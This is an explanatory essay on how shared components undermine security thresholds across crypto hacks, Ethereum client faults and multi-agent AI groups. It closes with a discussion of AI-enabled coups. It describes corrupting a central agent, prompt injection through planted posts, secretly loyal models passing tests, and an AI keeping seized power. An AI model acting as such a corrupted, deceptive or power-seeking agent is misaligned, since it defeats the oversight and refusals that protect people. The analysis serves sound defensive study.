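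### One company with four of nine keys

Ronin is a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity. In 2022, a "bridge" between Ronin and Ethereum held players' deposits, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators, each with its own key. That March, attackers forged two withdrawals and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million digital dollars (USDC), together worth around $622 million according to Fortune (2022).

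Ronin's *Back to Building* explains how the attackers got five signatures. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators. The attackers phished one of its employees and used that access to get into the company's systems and reach all four. They got the fifth signature through the Axie DAO, a separate organisation that had allowed Sky Mavis to sign some transactions on its behalf in November 2021, when the network was overloaded. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so the attackers could still use it.

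The attackers therefore got all five signatures from one break-in. In the formula, s was four and the fifth agent added almost nothing to the cost. The whole attack still cost more than one phishing message, because the attackers also had to work through the company's network and find the forgotten permission. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, a well-resourced team of North Korean state hackers.

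Sky Mavis responded by increasing the number of validators from nine to 11. It planned to have 21 within three months and hoped eventually to have more than 100. How much this helps depends on who runs them. Suppose a withdrawal needs 11 of 21 signatures. An intruder in Sky Mavis's systems would need seven more signatures if the company still ran only four validators, but only two more if it kept its old share, which would be about nine validators. Sky Mavis also said that the new bridge would require human involvement to release such large sums, a safeguard that doesn't depend on how many keys an attacker holds. The old bridge had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, and the company took six days to notice the theft.

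### One screen for every signer

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost even more in February 2025, approximately $1.5 billion according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). Bybit kept the money in a wallet that needed at least three people to approve each transaction. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes how the attackers obtained all the approvals without stealing anyone's key. The signers reviewed and signed transactions on a website run by a supplier, Safe{Wallet}. The attackers had altered the site's code so that it displayed a routine transfer while the signers approved a change that gave the attackers control of the wallet.

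The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports the interim findings of Sygnia, a security firm that investigated the theft. Sygnia found the altered code on every machine that Bybit's staff had used to start or sign the transaction, and traced it to Safe{Wallet}'s cloud storage. The attackers therefore obtained three approvals by compromising one supplier. heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* cites Safe's preliminary report that they had compromised one developer's laptop on February 4, 17 days before the theft.

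Each company had an interest in defending its own systems. Bybit (2025) stressed that investigators had found no breach of its infrastructure, and the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) stressed that reviewers had found no flaw in Safe's contracts or source code. But both accounts trace the attack to a single developer at Safe, which is what matters for counting compromises.

The signers could have checked the website against their signing devices or browser wallets, which could have shown that the transaction was unusual, though in a form that is hard for people to read. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers trusted the website and didn't look carefully. More signers might have helped a little. If each signer had a 10% chance of spotting the change, three signers would have had a 27% chance of catching it, and six a 47% chance. But the attackers could have deceived six signers without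 any extra break-ins.

AI agents can depend on a supplier in the same way. If all nine payment agents read invoices through one text-conversion program, someone who alters that program can show all nine a fake invoice that looks genuine. Running the agents on different base models won't help, because they all read the same false text. An agent that reads the original file directly might notice the difference.

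### One database for 1.5 million agents

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, stored the login credentials of all its agents in one database. In January 2026, researchers at Wiz took only minutes to find a configuration mistake that let anyone on the internet read and change the data. With the credentials, an outsider could have posted and sent messages as any of the 1.5 million registered agents, including the most popular ones.

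If Moltbook's agents had held a vote, an attacker taking over accounts one at a time would have needed about 750,000 of them to win a majority. The database gave access to every account at once, so more agents would have meant more stolen accounts without making the theft harder.

The credentials controlled the agents' Moltbook accounts, not the programs running on their owners' computers. But some private messages contained keys to other services, such as OpenAI's, and an outsider could have rewritten existing posts to plant instructions for the agents that read them. Wiz reported the mistake to Moltbook, which blocked access to the credentials in under two hours. Moltbook needed further rounds of repairs to close the remaining gaps, one of which still let outsiders edit posts.

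### What the incidents leave out

| Incident | Nominal threshold | Separate compromises | What the participants shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, 2022 | 5 of 9 signatures | 1 company | An operator with four keys and permission to use a fifth |
| Bybit, 2025 | 3 signatures | 1 supplier | The website where they signed |
| Moltbook, 2026 | About 750,000 accounts for a majority | 1 database | The store of login credentials |

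These cases show that a high threshold can fail to raise the number of compromises an attacker needs. They don't show how often this happens, because attacks that a threshold deterred rarely leave a record. Suppose thieves consider 100 wallets with several signers each, give up on 97 because they would have to deceive the signers separately, and rob three through a shared supplier. The thresholds would have protected 97 wallets, but the public would hear only about the three thefts. It would hear the same news if all 100 wallets had a weak supplier and the thieves had only had time to rob three.

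The Ronin theft suggests that the record misses attacks that a threshold stopped. When the attackers controlled Sky Mavis's four validators, they still couldn't withdraw anything. If someone had revoked the old permission in December, the attackers would have had to break into a second organisation, and might have given up. The threshold would then have worked, and outsiders would probably never have heard of it.

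### When separately written programs failed, and when they didn't

Ethereum keeps a fuller record, since anyone can see which blocks its participants missed. It also provides a test of diversity, because each participant runs one program that checks transactions and another that handles voting, and can choose among several versions of each, written by different teams. Votes are weighted by stake, and a block becomes final, meaning that reversing it would be extremely costly, once participants with two thirds of the stake support it. A fault that stops more than a third of the stake from voting prevents blocks from becoming final, and a fault that makes more than two thirds vote for an invalid block could make that block final.

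Having programs from different teams didn't prevent a shared error in February 2025 on Holesky, an Ethereum test network. After an upgrade, the programs that check transactions needed the address of the contract that handles deposits. The address is different on every Ethereum network, and Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* reports that three of the five teams hadn't set the right one for Holesky. Their programs, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, accepted an invalid block. Erigon and Reth worked correctly, according to EthStaker (2025).

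Most of the network ran one of the three faulty programs, so well over half of the votes went to the invalid block. Developers found the cause within an hour and soon released a fix. But Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* explains that even programs without the fault then struggled to get back to the valid record, because so many participants had already voted for the invalid one. No blocks became final for a long time. Five teams had written separate programs, but three of them got the same easily overlooked setting wrong, much as the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment had independently made the same mistakes.

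Diversity worked much better on the main Ethereum network on December 4, 2025. A fault in Prysm, one of the programs that handle voting, caused nearly every computer running it to exhaust its resources. *Mainnet postmortems*, by Prysm's developers at Offchain Labs, reports that participation fell to 75%. Over about four and a half hours, the network missed 248 of 1,344 scheduled blocks, and participants lost about 382 ether in rewards. Blocks still kept becoming final, as Data Always (2025) confirms in *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers*. The other programs didn't share the fault, and the participants running them held more than two thirds of the stake.

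The margin was only about eight percentage points, and a similar fault in May 2023 had exceeded it. Old votes overloaded several voting programs at once, including Prysm and Teku, because the votes took a lot of computing to verify. Participation dropped as low as 31%, and blocks twice briefly stopped becoming final before the network recovered without intervention. Another program, Lighthouse, kept working because its developers had chosen to have it discard such votes. Offchain Labs points out that this choice could have caused trouble if the network had split into rival versions, a case that Prysm's design handled better. Programs that respond differently to the same problem are useful partly because nobody knows in advance which response will be right.

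The network's protection depends on how the stake is divided as well as on the number of programs. Offchain Labs estimates that Lighthouse may have held more than 56% of the network shortly after the Prysm fault, and attributes this partly to the incident. At that share, a fault like Prysm's in Lighthouse alone would stop blocks from becoming final. To make an invalid block final, an attacker would need flaws in both Lighthouse and other programs holding about another 11% of the stake. All the faults described here were accidents, but they show how many separate flaws an attacker would have to find.

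### Which agent is worth corrupting?

In many groups of AI agents, the shared part is an agent, such as a manager that combines the others' answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Train Locally, Learn Together*, measured how much this position matters. They built groups of four agents on one small model, Qwen3-8B, and gave them 159 harmful requests. To simulate corruption, they replaced one or more agents with a version of the model that had largely lost its tendency to refuse.

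In one arrangement, three analysers worked separately and a synthesizer combined their answers. In the other, the agents formed a chain in which one solved the problem, the next looked for errors, a third corrected them and the last issued the final answer.

| Arrangement | Corrupted agents | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Three analysers and a synthesizer | None | 19.5% |
| | Any one analyser | 22.6% to 27.0% |
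| | The synthesizer | 52.8% |
| | All four | 73.0% |
| Chain | None | 17.6% |
| | The first agent | 42.8% |
| | Any one later agent | 18.9% to 20.8% |
| | All three later agents | 40.9% |
| | All four | 54.7% |

Corrupting the synthesizer achieved about three fifths of the effect of corrupting the whole group. Corrupting an analyser may have had no effect, since the increase was only five to 12 of the 159 requests and Chen and colleagues ran each test only once. Issuing the final answer doesn't explain the synthesizer's influence, because the last agent in the chain also did that and made almost no difference. The first agent in the chain mattered as much as the other three together, perhaps because they mostly edited what it had written.

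In groups of three to eight agents, corrupting the synthesizer raised harmful outputs by 23 to 33 percentage points, with no clear trend as analysers were added. If the attacker wants harmful output, the cost of corrupting this one agent is a better guide to the group's security than the number of agents. The experiment may understate the danger, because its corrupted synthesizer only refused less often, whereas one under an attacker's full control could ignore the analysers and write whatever the attacker wanted.

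Comparisons of centralised and decentralised groups give mixed results, so removing the central agent may not make a group safer. In *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) gave harmful tasks to groups of GPT-4o agents, without corrupting any of the agents, and recorded how often the groups completed them. Of the five group designs tested on tasks that involved running dangerous code, a centralised one completed the most (83.7%) and a decentralised one the fewest (24.5%). But another decentralised design completed 73% of these tasks, and on a different set of harmful tasks it completed the most of any design (65.9%), while one centralised design completed only 19%.

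A central agent can protect a group as well as endanger it. In two of the centralised designs, the coordinator stopped 79% and 87% of one set of harmful tasks before the other agents did anything. When Arora and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, the coordinators in those designs stopped only 43% and 6% of the tasks, and the agents below them did much more of the refusing. An attacker who corrupted the coordinator would remove the coordinator's protection. The remaining agents might still refuse, but only if they could tell what they were helping with. In one design, the coordinator handed out single actions such as clicking a button, and in 66% of harmful web tasks no agent objected.

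Hagag, Anderson and colleagues found similar inconsistency in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), which also tested harmful requests from users. With GPT-4o, groups organised around a central agent completed 31% of harmful browser tasks, compared with 16% for chains and 7% for groups in which every agent could talk to every other. On harmful coding tasks, the central arrangement had the lowest completion rate, at 17.5%, and chains had the highest, at 42.5%. The fully connected groups also completed fewer legitimate browser tasks, 81% compared with at least 95% for the other two arrangements.

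The choice of base model often made more difference than how the agents were arranged. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the harmful coding tasks. A company worried about harmful requests may gain more from a better model than from reorganising its agents. But a better model won't protect it from a fraudster who has changed the bank details in the shared database, because even an agent that refuses every harmful request will approve an invoice that matches the database.

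## What keeps total cost rising with the number of agents?

A company gains security from extra agents only if each one makes the attacker do more work or take more risk. Deposits can do this against bribery, and limits on how many identities one resource can support can do it against fake agents. If the attacker tries to fool or break into honest agents, the company can give the agents different protections, restore them before the attack is complete, or make it likely that one of them will report the attempt. All of these measures use company resources, and any of them can stop working even if the number of agents stays the same.

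### Making agents different

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, distinguish three ways to make systems fail differently:

- Separation keeps systems away from shared causes of failure, for example by putting them in different buildings or having isolated teams write their software.
- Forced diversity makes systems respond differently to causes they can't avoid sharing, for example by requiring each team to use a different algorithm.
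- Tailored diversity uses knowledge of each system's weaknesses to choose systems that are strong where the others are weak.

Separation can at best make failures independent, and Littlewood and Strigini don't expect it to achieve that, because some inputs are hard for every version. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model of this problem to versions built by different methods, for which different inputs may be hard. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (1996) explains why such versions can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

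If a random attack fools agent A with probability Q_A and agent B with probability Q_B, it fools both with probability Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B), where θ_A and θ_B are the probabilities that a particular attack fools A and B. The covariance is positive if the same attacks tend to fool both agents. If attacks that fool one agent tend to fail against the other, the covariance is negative and both are fooled less often than if their failures were independent.

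In this example, fraudsters send equal numbers of two kinds of false invoice, and the agents fail independently within each kind:

| Kind of fraud | Fools A | Fools B | Fools both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged documents | 18% | 2% | 0.36% |
| Planted instructions | 2% | 18% | 0.36% |
| Average | 10% | 10% | 0.36% |

With independent failures, 1% of the invoices would fool both agents. Two agents with A's weaknesses would both fail on 1.64%.

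Against two agents like A, a fraudster who can choose between the two kinds would send only forged documents, and would fool both agents 3.24% of the time. Against A and B, neither kind fools both agents more than 0.36% of the time. The fraudster could put both tricks in one invoice, which would fool both agents about 3.9% of the time if neither trick gave the other away. But that requires two working attacks instead of one, so the second agent still adds to the cost.

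Littlewood warns that negative covariance may be very rare in practice. In a worked example with invented data, a mixed pair fails 6.6% of the time, which is less often than the matched pairs (9.1% and 7.6%) but more than twice the 2.9% that independence would imply. Littlewood and Miller advise designers who have no reason to prefer any type of component to use every type available and repeat each as little as possible. If one type is much more reliable than the others, two of that type may be better than a mixed pair.

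Using different base models is a form of forced diversity, and it reduced joint failures only modestly in tests on accidental errors. A company could instead tailor its agents to have different weaknesses by pairing a language model with an ordinary program that compares account numbers. The program can't follow instructions planted in an invoice, and the model may flag an odd letter about new bank details. To choose such pairs, the company needs to know how each agent performs against each kind of attack. Littlewood and Strigini found that most published tests of intrusion detectors gave only averages, which don't show where the detectors' weaknesses overlap.

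### Evidence from operating systems

Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, measured how often different operating systems have the same security flaw, using 2,270 flaws reported in 11 systems between 1994 and 2011. They assumed that a single attack would work on every system with a given flaw, which is pessimistic because each system may need its own version of the attack. They also counted the flaws that would remain on a server that runs no unnecessary applications and can be attacked only over the network.

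| Pair of systems | Shared flaws | Shared flaws on stripped-down servers |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 265 | 85 |
| Debian and Red Hat | 66 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 57 | 33 |
| Solaris and Windows 2003 | 8 | 1 |
| OpenBSD and Debian | 2 | 0 |
| NetBSD and Ubuntu | 0 | 0 |

Systems from the same family often reuse code and so share flaws. On stripped-down servers, 18 of the 55 possible pairs of systems had no flaw in common. Of the flaws that affected more than one system, 130 affected two, 43 affected three and only seven affected four or more.

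Garcia and colleagues also tested whether past flaws predict future ones. They used data from 2000 to 2009 to choose sets of four systems, then counted the flaws reported in the next two years. The sets chosen for ordinary servers had two shared flaws each, and those chosen for stripped-down servers had none. Four servers can tolerate one Byzantine member, so an attacker has to corrupt two. Corrupting two servers in one of these sets would usually have taken two undiscovered flaws instead of one.

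The database could make the systems look more different than they are, because some flaws are never recorded and people who report a flaw in one system may not check the others. Garcia and colleagues cite a study of 2,356 flaws in all kinds of software, 21% of which affected more than one vendor. Language models from different companies probably have more in common than OpenBSD and Windows do, since the same injected text often works on several of them. The low counts of shared flaws in operating systems therefore probably understate how often AI agents share flaws.

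The supply of different products is also limited. Tolerating four Byzantine servers requires 13 servers in total, more than the number of systems in the study. Older releases can help fill the gap. Among 17 releases of Debian and Red Hat, 85% of the pairs shared no reported flaw, though old releases may not work with current hardware or software.

Diversity also costs money. Obelheiro and colleagues cite estimates that each additional version of a program costs 70% to 80% as much as the first. At 75%, nine versions cost seven times as much as one. Buying existing products is cheaper, and so is renting different base models, but staff must still test and maintain each one. Diversity may also make service less reliable. *N-Variant Systems* describes a design that compares different versions of a program, so an attack that could have stolen or altered data can at worst shut the service down.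 Its designers count that as a success, but a company that has to pay its suppliers on time may not accept the interruption.

### When a weaker agent lowers security

Suppose a company has five agents with distinct protections that each cost $10,000 to overcome. Corrupting a majority costs $30,000. If the company adds four agents with different but weaker protections that cost $1,000 each, a majority becomes five of nine. The attacker can then corrupt the four weak agents and one strong one for $14,000. The new agents make the group larger and more diverse, but they cut the cost of corrupting a majority by more than half.

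The result depends on what the weaker agents replace. Suppose instead that the company starts with nine copies of one agent, which share a single $10,000 protection. Replacing five of them with agents that have distinct $3,000 protections raises the cost of a majority to $13,000, because the attacker has to corrupt the four remaining copies and one of the new agents. The result also depends on the decision rule. If the company keeps its five strong voters and also requires approval from a weaker agent, forcing a payment through becomes slightly more expensive, but blocking one becomes much cheaper.

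OscarD (2025) argues in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* that a sufficiently capable attacker can get through any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. No number of ordinary firewalls and antivirus programs will stop a state that knows of flaws no one else has discovered, so one highly secure layer would be better. A commenter compares weak layers to six children standing in front of a tank. Another replies that safety engineers add barriers because even good ones fail, and don't treat the number of barriers as an excuse for weak ones. OscarD answers that budgets are limited, so money spent on more layers can't be spent on strengthening existing ones.

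Evidence is mixed on whether a fixed budget is better spent on one excellent program or on three ordinary ones that vote. The software engineer Les Hatton argued in 1997 that the three would be more reliable. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, checked this against two earlier experiments. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a vote of three failed 19 times less often than a single program on average. When Littlewood and colleagues left out the nine worst programs, to imitate better development, the advantage grew to 47 times. In the other experiment, the advantage was 64 times in a test condition where single programs failed often, but only twofold in the condition where they failed least. Neither experiment was designed to answer this question, and Littlewood and colleagues conclude that nobody can assume several different programs are the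 better use of the money.

All these figures describe accidental failures. Relying on a single excellent agent has a further disadvantage against an attacker, who needs only one undiscovered flaw to corrupt it. A company therefore has more reason to pay for a second, different agent if it is unsure how strong its best one is.

### Restoring agents before the attack is complete

Regular resets, like the nightly ones in the earlier example, can stop a slow attacker. Suppose an attacker corrupts one agent every ten days and needs five of the nine. If the company restores all nine every 30 days, the attacker never holds more than three at once.

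One team can corrupt any number of agents given enough time, but if the agents are periodically restored, the attacker must hire enough teams to corrupt k agents within a single period. That means two teams for five agents and 17 for fifty. The cost therefore rises with the number of agents again, provided that each agent still takes ten days to corrupt.

That condition fails if restoring the agents also restores their flaws, because the attacker still knows how to exploit them. After 50 days of work, the attacker has a method for each of five agents and can use all five in one afternoon. If the agents share a base model and one text fools them all, the first ten days are enough. Restoration still removes false memories and planted files, but a model with the same weights and instructions will be just as easy to fool with the same text.

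Each renewal must therefore make the attacker's knowledge out of date. Replacing a secret key does this, because knowing the old key doesn't help an attacker guess the new one. For software, Garcia and colleagues describe a method by Roeder and Schneider that periodically restarts each server with an automatically altered version of its program. The new version does the same job but arranges its memory differently, so an attack designed for the old one will probably crash the program instead of taking control of it. There is no equally simple way to alter a language model. A company could rotate its agents among several base models, but an attacker who has a method for each model can wait for the right combination.

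Developers may also repair one flaw while an attacker is still searching for the last, as Garcia and colleagues point out. Suppose the attacker finds a flaw every ten days, and each flaw already found has a 10% chance of being repaired in any ten-day period. When the attacker finds the fifth, the chance that the other four all still work is 35%. For an attack that needs ten flaws, the chance that the first nine still work when the tenth is found is under 1%, so the attacker has to keep finding replacements. Repairs have this effect only if the agents have different flaws and someone other than the attacker is looking for them.

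Agents can't work while they restart for renewal, so the company needs spare ones or must accept interruptions. They may also lose useful things they have learned since the last clean copy was made. The stored copies and the program that installs them become shared components, and an attacker who alters them can corrupt every agent at the next renewal.

### The risk that somebody reports the attack

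Each agent an attacker approaches may also report the attempt. If each approach has a 5% chance of being reported, independently of the others, an attacker who approaches five agents has a 77% chance of staying unnoticed. That chance falls to about 8% with 50 approaches and about 0.6% with 100, which an attacker might need to corrupt 50 agents if half the approaches fail. The chance of staying unnoticed shrinks exponentially with the number of approaches, even if each one costs almost no money.

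Reporting protects against the attack only if someone responds in time. If the attacker sends the same text to all 50 agents at once, there is still a 92% chance that at least one reports it. But if the agents release the payment within a minute and staff read reports the next morning, the money will already be gone. Reports also come too late if the attacker works through the agents one at a time but finishes before anyone reacts.

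Shared blind spots help the attacker more. If the 50 agents run on one base model and always notice the same things, either all of them report the attacker's text or none does. The attacker then goes unnoticed 95% of the time, however many agents there are. An attacker who can obtain copies of the agents can also practice on them without being reported, so only the final version of the attack carries any risk.

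A company can respond by holding large payments for a day and investigating any that a single agent reports. The delay itself does little harm, but false alarms become common as the group grows. If each agent wrongly reports 1% of honest invoices, independently of the others, a group of 50 raises at least one false alarm on 39% of them. Requiring two reports reduces this to about 9%, but it also lets a fraudulent invoice through when only one agent reports it. If a single report can stop a payment, an attacker can also block payments by corrupting one agent.

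Reports are more valuable when they include the attacker's text, because the company can then test every agent against it and warn other companies. When one attack can defeat many agents because they share a protection, one repair can also help them all.

### When AI systems replace the people who could refuse

People who plot to seize a government face the same risk of exposure and also need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse orders or warn others. In August 1991, Soviet officials who tried to take power gave up after three days, partly because members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a very small group, or even one person, could seize power without their support.

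Suppose a coup requires 1,000 people, each with a 5% chance of exposing it. The plot has practically no chance of staying secret. If AI systems replace 900 of the people, the chance is still only 0.6%, but if they replace 990, it rises to 60%. If the systems are copies that obey one person, they add workers without adding anyone who might refuse. The protection that comes from needing many people could seem intact through most of the transition and then weaken quickly.

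Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this might happen. Military or political leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to them. People inside an AI company could secretly train its systems to serve them, and those systems might pass security tests, and an army might later use them. Or a few people could have sole access to AI with exceptional abilities in areas such as hacking, strategy and weapons design.

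The historical comparison needs qualifying because a coup has never required everyone's active consent. Soldiers and officials often follow whichever side they expect to win, so, as with bribed voters, it can take little to gain their cooperation once they think the outcome is settled. The argument also assumes AI that can do nearly all the essential work, including physical work. As long as people hold indispensable posts, they can still stop a coup by refusing to cooperate.

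AI systems might also refuse. If developers train a model reliably to reject illegal orders, every copy should reject them, including copies in posts where a frightened person might have obeyed. But one successful change to the model could remove that refusal from every copy. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* adds that the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, with few people available to control it, and an AI with other goals could then keep the power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it would make an attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

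Davidson and colleagues propose that AI developers set and enforce rules against such uses, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share access to their most capable systems with several parties. They want governments to oversee developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If five suppliers each provided a fifth of an army's systems, someone who secretly altered one supplier's model would control only a fifth of them. That is much better than control of the whole army, but five suppliers still offer far fewer separate chances of refusal than thousands of soldiers did.

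Buying from several suppliers also gives little protection against a leader who already has the authority to command all the systems. Such a leader can give every system the same order, so they don't have to overcome each supplier's protections separately. Protection then depends on whether the systems will refuse an illegal order and whether the leader can replace the ones that do.
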